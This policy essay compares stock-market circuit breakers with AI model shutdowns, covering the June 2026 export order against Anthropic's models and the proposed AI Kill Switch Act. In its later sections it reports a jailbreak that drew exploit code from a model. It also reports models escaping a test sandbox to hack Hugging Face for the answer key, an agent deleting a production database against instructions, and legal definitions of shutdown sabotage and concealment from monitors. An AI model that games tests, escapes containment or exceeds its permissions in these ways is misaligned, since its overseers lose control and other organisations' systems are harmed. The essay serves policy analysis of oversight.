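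As a check, the study repeated the test on five trading days in June 2015, when the index twice fell more than 5 percent with no circuit breaker in force. Closeness to an imaginary threshold did not reliably predict jumps. The check is a good idea, but the evidence is thin. The main sample contains only ten jumps. The June estimate points in the same direction as the January one and is nearly half as large, so it neither establishes an effect nor rules one out. The study also says that no major economic news arrived during the four days, which is hard to reconcile with what was happening to the yuan.

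Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market. They compared mainland companies' ordinary A-shares with their B-shares, a separate class priced in foreign currency, and found that the halts delayed prices in reaching the right level and contributed to volatility and speculation.

### How far apart to put the tiers

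Analysts and investors complained that the two Chinese thresholds were too low and too close together, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). When trading resumed after the first halt, the index was at most two percentage points from the second threshold, which would close the market until the next day. On Thursday the gap was 1.62 points, because the first halt took effect at a fall of 5.38 percent. 唐 (2016), a Shanghai newspaper reporter, gives the exchange's explanation that calculating the index and stopping the trading systems took time.

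A gap this small undermines the purpose of the first halt, which is to bring buyers back. The 15-minute pause gave investors time to realise that another 2 percent fall would stop them from selling until the next day. Buying at the reopening was therefore risky, and anybody who wanted to sell had perhaps a few minutes to do it.

By a rough calculation, the market could easily have reached the second threshold without any panic. In Jian and colleagues' data, one-minute moves in CSI 300 futures had a standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, of 0.18 percent during the four days. If each minute's move were independent of the last, the typical move over two hours would be 0.18 × √120, or about 2 percent, and the market would have about a one in three chance of falling 2 percent at some point in that time. The chance of crossing a six-point gap at the same volatility would be about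 one in 400. Real markets make very large moves more often than this calculation assumes, but they would still be much more likely to cross a two-point gap than a six-point one.

The small gap between the thresholds made a closure likely, but it doesn't explain why the closure came so quickly. On Thursday the index crossed that gap in two minutes. Even if those minutes had contained all the movement that the 15-minute halt had held back, the typical move would have been about 0.75 percent, less than half the gap. Something else, quite possibly investors' rush to sell, made the closure almost immediate.

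| Market and date | First threshold | Next threshold | Gap | Trading time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.6 points | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | Under 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | About 2 minutes |
| United States, four days in March 2020 | 7% | 13% | 6 points | Never reached the next threshold |

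The pattern is suggestive, but on the first three days the second tier was both close to the first and severe, because it ended trading for the day. In the United States today, the 13 percent tier brings only another 15-minute pause. The table therefore can't show whether the size of the gap or the severity of the next tier matters more. South Korea's rule, which halted trading twice in July 2026, has both a wide gap and a mild second tier. Its first two tiers are seven points apart, and each halts trading for 20 minutes.

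Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, thinks the level of China's first threshold was also a mistake. He advises setting wider thresholds in markets where prices normally move more, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. China's first threshold was 5 percent, compared with 7 percent in the United States, even though the Chinese market was more volatile.

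### The United States in March 2020

The coronavirus pandemic triggered the US rule four times in ten days. The rule had last stopped trading in 1997. The figures below come from the exchanges' study of the four halts, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | 15-minute halt began | S&P 500's lowest point that day | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
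| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt, though on 9 March it first recovered to a loss of 5.5 percent. The MWCB Working Group nevertheless concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its main measure was how far the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved from one second to the next. These movements were unusually large before the halts and shrank soon after trading resumed.

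Other signs were also good. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as ordinary opening auctions had in January. Some stocks then hit their individual price bands, but usually the upper one, because prices were recovering faster than the bands allowed.

These results are weaker than they look. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, and the MWCB Working Group itself notes that the first 15 minutes of the day are often the most volatile, so price movements would probably have eased later in the morning anyway. The group concludes that volatility returned to about January's level, but its analysis found this only for exchange-traded products. Ordinary shares settled at the level of other turbulent days that spring. The exchanges were also assessing their own rule,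 with advice from large trading firms.

On the magnet effect, the MWCB Working Group argued that prices had not settled at either threshold. On 16 March the index came within a percentage point of the 13 percent threshold, then turned back. On 11 March it fell 6.07 percent, short of the 7 percent threshold. This is reasonable evidence against a strong pull towards the 13 percent tier. It is weaker evidence about the 7 percent tier, because what happens after a halt can't show whether people hurried to sell before it. The group declined to draw any conclusion about the 20 percent tier, which closes the market and is where Chen's model predicts the strongest effect.

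In 2016, the advisory subcommittee that wanted to return the first US threshold to 10 percent cited evidence from China of selling before a halt. The only person who sat on both bodies decided, after seeing the data from March 2020, that no change was needed.

We can learn little from the three morning halts about selling before a halt, because most of the fall happened overnight. Futures had already dropped to their overnight limit of 5 percent, and on 16 March the stock market was open for only about a second before trading halted. If Subrahmanyam is right that sellers move between markets, some may have used a large S&P 500 fund that trades before the market opens. Trading in the fund before the opening was five to nine times its January level on the halt days. But it was also about six times that level on other turbulent days, so the halt rule may not have contributed to the increase.

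Only the 18 March halt followed a gradual decline. Prices began dropping at around 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach the threshold. For most kinds of security, the number of shares on offer at the best prices in the last few minutes before the halt was about the same as in January, so buyers had not disappeared. That counts against a panic, but it also makes the purpose of the halt less clear.

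Coordination with the futures market still depended on people. Chicago Mercantile Exchange staff waited on a conference call to hear that the threshold had been reached, then manually halted trading about a minute later. Over the four days, traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays. Options exchanges cancelled around 5,000 trades that arrived late.

Studies of the four halts have reached different conclusions. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) uses records of individual trades and quotes. Right after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and purchases increased most in the shares that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts made conditions worse at first but then helped to stabilise the market. Greenwald and Stein would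 predict these purchases if a pause brings bargain hunters back.

Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) also used detailed trading data and found that selling pressure eased after the halts. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. However, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought the same market falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold.

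Because there had been few halts to study, Chen and colleagues used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure, moment by moment, how far the market was from the nearest threshold, as Vereckey explains. As the market neared a threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. Volatility rose faster the closer the market got, as the model predicts.

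That last result is the most interesting but also the least certain. According to the MWCB Working Group, the S&P 500 had fallen at least 6 percent on only five days since the current rules began, all of them between 9 and 18 March 2020. The evidence about the final percentage point before a halt must therefore come largely from those days. Markets also tend to become more volatile in any steep fall, whether or not a halt is near. The results are consistent with the magnet effect, but they would look similar if investors had simply become more frightened as the news got worse.

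Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market neared the threshold in March 2020, and thought it would probably have kept functioning without the halts. He would prefer regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading rather than rely only on the size of the fall.

### The missing comparison

The effect of a halt is hard to measure because nobody can see how the same day would have gone without it. If the market had stayed open on 9 March, the index might have recovered sooner, or it might have fallen 13 percent before lunch. Every study has to use a substitute for that unseen day, and each substitute has a weakness.

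Halts happen only on the worst days, so other days are a poor comparison, though the simplest one. The MWCB Working Group compared the four halt days with the rest of the period from late February to 1 May 2020, so its comparison days excluded the steepest falls. Later days are also a poor comparison, because governments act in a crisis. On 17 March the US central bank announced new emergency lending and the White House backed payments to households, and the S&P 500 rose 6 percent. Some of the apparent recovery after a halt may be a response to such measures.

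Another approach is to compare shares affected by a rule with similar shares that are not. Li and Yao used a version called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. A market-wide halt stops every US share at once, so a comparison group is hard to find.

Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because the countries differ in so much else. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. The rules may not have worked, or countries with more volatile markets may have been more likely to adopt them.

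Simulations can compare the same trading day with and without a halt. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) does this with computer-generated traders and a burst of mistaken orders, and finds that a circuit breaker prevents large price swings. But the mistaken orders arrive for a fixed period, and that period continues during the halt, so fewer of them reach the market. The result makes sense for a fault that will soon end by itself, but it is little guide to how a halt affects frightened investors, who may still want to sell after the pause.

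A circuit breaker can also change behaviour on days when it never triggers. The Brady report suggested that a published rule might discourage investors from strategies that depend on selling huge amounts quickly. In Chen's model, a breaker lowers prices slightly all day, even when they are far from the threshold. Either effect would be spread across thousands of ordinary days, so it would be very hard to detect by studying the few days with halts.

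Halts and price limits on single stocks provide many more cases, and most research on the magnet effect uses them. Jian and colleagues list studies that find the effect, including one from Taiwan, and others that don't. Even if these studies agreed, their results might not apply to market-wide halts, because an investor who can't sell one stock can usually raise money by selling another, which a market-wide halt prevents.

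## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off all users of its two newest AI models. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, and the company couldn't tell which users were foreign. When US share prices collapsed in March 2020, anyone could look up how far the index had to fall before trading stopped, but Anthropic's users had nothing similar to consult.

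Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

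### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the weakness.

Accounts differ on what happened after the government learned of the report. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and objects that officials had offered only verbal evidence of it.

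Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, LBC reported. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

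Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The two sides argued about a different reason in public. Lutnick gave no details, so Anthropic had to infer that the jailbreak had prompted his concern.

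Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". After three days, most had probably not come to depend on it, but some customers had. The legal-technology company Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June and called the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Many of them worried that it would weaken the people who protect American computer systems.

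### An export power applied to a service

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. It usually changes these requirements through public rules, but it can also privately send a single company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

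Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

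Neither provision clearly covers using a chatbot. When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on the server and only an answer comes back. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a prompt hardly releases the model. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might use huge numbers of answers to train a copy. But the same regulations exempt ready-to-run software from this rule, even though engineers can, with enough work, reconstruct the original code.

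Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal basis at least plausible. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he considers what the government might have been controlling. The model weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have been needed to fix the problem.

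The government might instead have been controlling dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, since the regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. That theory would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was in dispute. Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into export law. Rozenshtein notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, and that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to change that.

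Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" and argued that Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch AI models on and off. This was his main complaint, and it would apply even if a court upheld the order. Officials had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be or who had to confirm it. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether other models had the same capability, what criteria would restore access, and who would decide.

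### The case for acting first

Sacks said the administration had issued the order "reluctantly", after asking Anthropic to act voluntarily. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, and rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe.

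The Knight Capital case gives this defence some support, because the firm's engineers should have disconnected their faulty system before looking for the cause. Officials who believed a jailbreak let strangers operate a cyberweapon had a similar reason to stop the service before settling the argument.

Knight's unwanted positions, however, were visible and growing, while the government published no evidence that anyone had used the jailbreak to cause harm. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 was withdrawn. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it tested only what Amazon had reported. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials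 had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Because the order had no published trigger, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was a safety decision or a punishment. Stock exchanges avoid this doubt by announcing in advance that they will halt trading at a set threshold, such as a 7 percent fall.

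### How a partial restriction became a full one

The stated danger came from military intelligence users in a few countries, but the order covered everyone, anywhere, who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, along with organisations incorporated abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it extended the restriction to Americans as well.

Anthropic had ways of restricting access selectively, but none sorted users by nationality. It already blocked use from inside China, but location is a poor guide to nationality. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in Ohio is a foreign person under the order, while an American student in Paris is not. Anthropic also knew which companies held accounts, but an American company may employ foreigners, and an app built on the API may have users whom Anthropic can't identify.

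Nobody could have built a passport check for a worldwide service in 90 minutes. Anthropic also risked prosecution if it let a foreign user through, but the order set no penalty for cutting off an American.

Restricting what the model could do would not have satisfied the order either, because the order depended on who was using the model. Fable 5 already sent certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could have widened that filter. But even if Fable 5 had refused all security work, Anthropic would still have needed a licence to let a German user use it for any purpose.

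The first partial restriction that worked came two weeks later. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Anthropic now had to check only whether an organisation was on the list. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the other model but returned first because the government could name its users.

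A government could make orders based on nationality workable by requiring providers to check citizenship in advance. Dean Ball, a former White House official, responded to the June order by telling people to expect such checks. Providers would have to collect identity documents from enormous numbers of people in case an order came. Restricting particular organisations or types of request would burden users much less and use controls that providers already have.

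### The order beside a trading halt

| Feature | US market-wide halt | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Published percentage falls in the S&P 500 | No published trigger |
| Duration | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | "Until further notice"; the controls lasted 18 days |
| Scope | All US shares, which exchanges can stop trading | Foreign nationals, whom Anthropic could not identify |
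| Restart | An auction for each share | Talks between Anthropic and the government |
| Notice to users | Thresholds known before trading opens | None before the order |

The missing trigger also affected other companies. Anthropic argued that no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak, so treating any narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would halt new releases across the industry. After the order, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak in that report would have scored low on added capability.

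A fixed duration would be harder to copy, because a safeguard isn't repaired just by waiting. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order that would lapse unless the government justified it in writing within 30 days. Those deadlines alone might not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted less than 30 days. Rasser's milder steps would probably have made more difference. He proposes repair and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and narrower access and more detailed logging for a moderate increase in misuse risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress the following month, also provides for graduated measures.

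The restart looked more like the one after Nasdaq's kill switch, where a firm must explain what went wrong and why it is safe to resume trading. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also said government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

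Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the remaining risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. The terms went beyond repairing the fault. DW, drawing on a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, as well as computing power to test them. Anthropic had to find out during the talks what would be enough to get the controls lifted, unlike a broker cut off by Nasdaq, which knows beforehand what it must explain.

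One reason to keep the exact moment of a shutdown secret is that someone planning to misuse a model might rush to do so before access ended, much as investors may rush to sell before a halt. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria for a shutdown, and secrecy also affects companies that have received no order. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that after the June order, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request. The president's executive order of 2 June had described sharing models with the government before release as voluntary, but Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share them.

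## The AI Kill Switch Act and its graduated measures

On 23 July 2026, six weeks after the June order, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would let the government order a company to slow or stop an AI model. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) complains that officials had to improvise in June with a trade law that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. The bill lists measures from throttling to full shutdown, so on paper it looks much like a tiered circuit breaker.

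The sponsors' draft of 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), gives the most detail on how the act would work. Judging by Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the version they introduced ten days later has the same coverage thresholds, reporting deadline, maximum penalties and testing exemption.

### The Hugging Face breach

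On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had not yet released the other. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI said it had been measuring the models' hacking skills by prompting them to attempt complex attacks.

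The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from outside systems. In Lieu's account, they found that the quickest way to pass the test was to get the answer key, which was on Hugging Face's servers. They took tens of thousands of actions to reach it, and several agents exchanged messages about weaknesses they had found. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a reposted opinion article, adds that the sandbox had a limited internet connection to download software tools, and that the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. They were outside the sandbox for four days and used exposed login details to enter at least four other services.

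Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had entered other companies' systems. In those cases, a contractor had wrongly left the models with internet access. Meta disclosed a similar incident.

If the OpenAI models were running on the company's own servers throughout, as seems likely, OpenAI could have stopped them at any point in those four days. But it did not know that anything was wrong. Citigroup had the same problem in May 2022. A law that guarantees a working switch helps with this kind of accident only if there is also a way to alert people that they need to use it.

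### Which companies and models

The draft covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, priced at US rental rates. If renting one AI chip costs $2.50 an hour, the threshold is 40 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 83 days. If the price halves, the same training run counts as $50 million and the draft no longer covers the system, although it is just as capable. The threshold would therefore become harder to reach as computing gets cheaper, whereas the point thresholds of 1988 became easier to reach as they went out of date.

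The draft AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that. In 1988, financial regulators expected such reviews but did not require them.

A company must also offer the system to others, for example through an API, and must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The draft leaves unclear whether that phrase means the particular model or all of the company's large AI systems. If it means the particular model, no model can be covered in the year of its release. Claude Fable 5, for instance, came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The broader reading would cover the newest models too, which is surely closer to what the sponsors want.

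The definition also covers companies that operate a product built on someone else's model. Such a company could cut off its own customers but could not stop the model for anyone else, so several companies might have to maintain switches for different parts of one service.

The bill as written does not cover open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Lieu told CNBC that they are a difficult problem because users can change them however they like after release (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The draft does require the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies distribute their weights.

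### What companies must be able to do

The Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to maintain certain switches.

| Measure | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Stop inference | The rules must require it |
| End users' access | The rules must require it |
| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | The rules must require it |
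| Shut down the system | The rules must require it |
| Throttle the speed of inference, user access or computing power | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
| Disable or restrict one capability | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
| Suspend the system | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
| Move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version | The Secretary must consider requiring it |

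All the throttling measures are in the second group. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announces that the Act would "establish a graduated response framework", and Lieu calls the response "graduated by design". Under the draft, however, the Secretary could comply with the law by considering a graduated framework and deciding that the four compulsory switches were enough.

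Even if the Secretary adopted the framework, someone would still have to design it, because the draft calls for measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk but doesn't specify which measure applies at which level. A stock exchange can look up whether a 9 percent fall calls for a 15-minute pause or an early close, but the draft gives AI companies no similar rule for choosing between halving request limits and suspending a model.

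One of the bill's compulsory switches is more selective than a full shutdown. A company would have to be able to suspend a "use pattern", which might mean, for example, all requests that look like attempts to find weaknesses in a bank's software. Unlike nationality, which was the basis of the June order, a pattern of use is visible to the provider, though the provider would still need a way to recognise it.

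The draft calls its optional list a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The term "deployment corrections" comes from the 2023 paper of that name by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, written for AI developers planning their own response to problems after a release. The bill includes the paper's main ideas, including limits on access, restrictions on single capabilities and, in the extreme case, shutdown. It also allows a government official to order these measures and adds the option of returning to an earlier version.

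Falling back to an older version is probably the most useful measure on the list for customers. In June, customers whose software could switch to one of Anthropic's older models were able to keep working. But the older version must still work and be free of the fault, unlike the old code that Knight Capital's engineers restored.

### Four kinds of incident

The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which the draft defines as any of the following:

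- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

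Only the second of the four definitions includes a number, and people can count it only after the harm has happened. The other three don't require harm, so an AI agent that hid a minor shortcut from monitoring software would meet the third.

Loss of control is the broadest. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises it as a risky action the developer did not intend. The draft's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions, obtains its own weights without permission, or disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context". Lieu's article describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a problem with login details. The damage was presumably far below $100 million, but the company's owners would have considered the context high-stakes, and the agent reported that it had broken its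 instructions.

A definition this wide makes it less likely that a dangerous event falls outside the law. It also means that any provider with millions of users may have a covered incident under way most of the time. The definition would then do little to limit when the Secretary can act, and the Secretary would have to decide which incidents deserve an order.

### The emergency order

The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but does not need their agreement. The Secretary must also determine that a covered incident "has occurred", which is a narrower condition than the sponsors describe. Lieu writes of orders against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", and his office's announcement refers to systems that "can" cause catastrophic harm. In the draft, credible risk matters only for the graduated framework that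 the Secretary has to consider. An official with excellent evidence of an imminent disaster would still have to find that a covered incident had already occurred, although the definitions are so broad that this may not be hard.

The order can require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", including the four compulsory measures. Throttling is presumably allowed too, since the list is not exclusive. But the Secretary could then order a slowdown that the rules never required the company to be able to carry out. This gap may not matter much for the large providers, which already limit request rates.

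Suppose that at noon on 1 March the Secretary orders a company to shut down a model. The company has until noon on 3 March to petition for reconsideration, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the company petitions at the last moment, the Secretary has until 8 March to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it files by 30 April. The draft sets no deadline for the court to rule.

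Keeping the order in force during the petition is reasonable, because otherwise any company could keep a dangerous model running for another week by objecting. But a mistaken order then does much more harm than a false alarm on a stock exchange, where nobody needs to appeal because trading restarts after 15 minutes. The draft sets no time limit on an order and no test for lifting it. A shutdown could outlast the incident that justified it, and the company would have to find out in negotiations what would satisfy the government, as Anthropic did in June.

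Customers would fare somewhat better than they did in June, because a company under an order must tell its users about it, as far as practicable, and explain how it might affect them. The company must also preserve the model's weights and the records of what the system did, so shutting down a system cannot mean deleting it. The Secretary must check that the company has complied and report to Congress on the incident and the order, though the draft sets no deadline for the report. Information that companies submit would be exempt from public-records requests.

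After a hearing, a company that broke the Act's general requirements could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. A company at the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the maximum penalty for each day of defiance would equal about two weeks' revenue. For a company earning $100 million a day, the same penalty would be a fifth of daily revenue, which is painful but conceivably worth paying.

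### Who has to act first

A market-wide halt needs no official's decision. Under the draft, the Secretary must learn of an incident, understand it well enough to decide that it fits one of the definitions, consult two other officials and choose a response. This process lets the Secretary consider things that no index measures. It also takes time and leaves room for suspicion that officials are acting for some other reason, as there was with the June order.

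The SEC's market access rule is stricter than the bill because it requires a broker to block its own bad orders automatically. The Kill Switch Act would require an AI company to be able to stop its model, but not to actually stop it unless ordered to. If a company saw its model doing damage, its only duty under the draft would be to report the incident within 15 days. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity would push most companies to act much sooner, but Knight Capital was slow to disconnect its faulty program even as its losses mounted.

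The fifteen-day reporting deadline is also long, given that the officials who can order a shutdown depend on the report. The OpenAI models were loose for four days, so the episode could have ended before OpenAI had to report it. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days.

The draft doesn't require companies to test their switches regularly either. CISA could include tests in its rules, but the draft's only check comes after an emergency order, when the Secretary verifies that the company has obeyed. Another clause excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The sponsors probably had paperwork and minor bugs in mind, but a broken kill switch is also a technical defect, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might escape a penalty by repairing it a few weeks later.

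### Would the bill have covered the breach?

All four kinds of incident count only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The Hugging Face breach began during such testing, with a model OpenAI had not yet offered to anyone. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article against the bill, concludes that the bill excludes the events that prompted it.

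That may go slightly too far. The draft says that red-teaming takes place "in a controlled environment", and a model that spent four days moving around the internet was not really in one. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the models left the sandbox. OpenAI could answer that the models were still working on their assigned test, and that the draft does not define "other structured testing" and so does not limit it to a controlled environment. OpenAI could also argue that an unreleased model is not part of what it offers to third parties.

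There is good reason for some exemption, because developers deliberately provoke models into hiding things and resisting shutdown to learn whether they will. If each success counted as a covered incident, companies would have a reason to look less hard for this behavior. An exemption only for conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment would protect that work, and the Act would clearly cover what happened at Hugging Face.

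The June order matches the bill's terms no better than the other episode does. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak sounds a lot like red-teaming, and the government said it was worried about future misuse. Lieu's office nevertheless says that the bill addresses the problems behind both episodes. The bill also would not prevent a repeat of the June order, because the draft does not take away the Commerce Department's power to use export law.

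### Objections to a government-held switch

CyberScoop's article compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the following year. The article argues that a compulsory kill switch is also a deliberate weakness and that attackers will look for it. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the Clipper Chip exposed private messages and a kill switch would only make a service unavailable.

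The draft bill would let the government order a company to use a switch, but would not give it access to the company's systems. Providers can already cut off accounts and withdraw models, as Anthropic showed in June, so an attacker who took over those controls could use them to do damage today. The bill could still increase the risk if companies responded by building a faster way to shut down fully, with fewer people's approval, or if someone forged an order.

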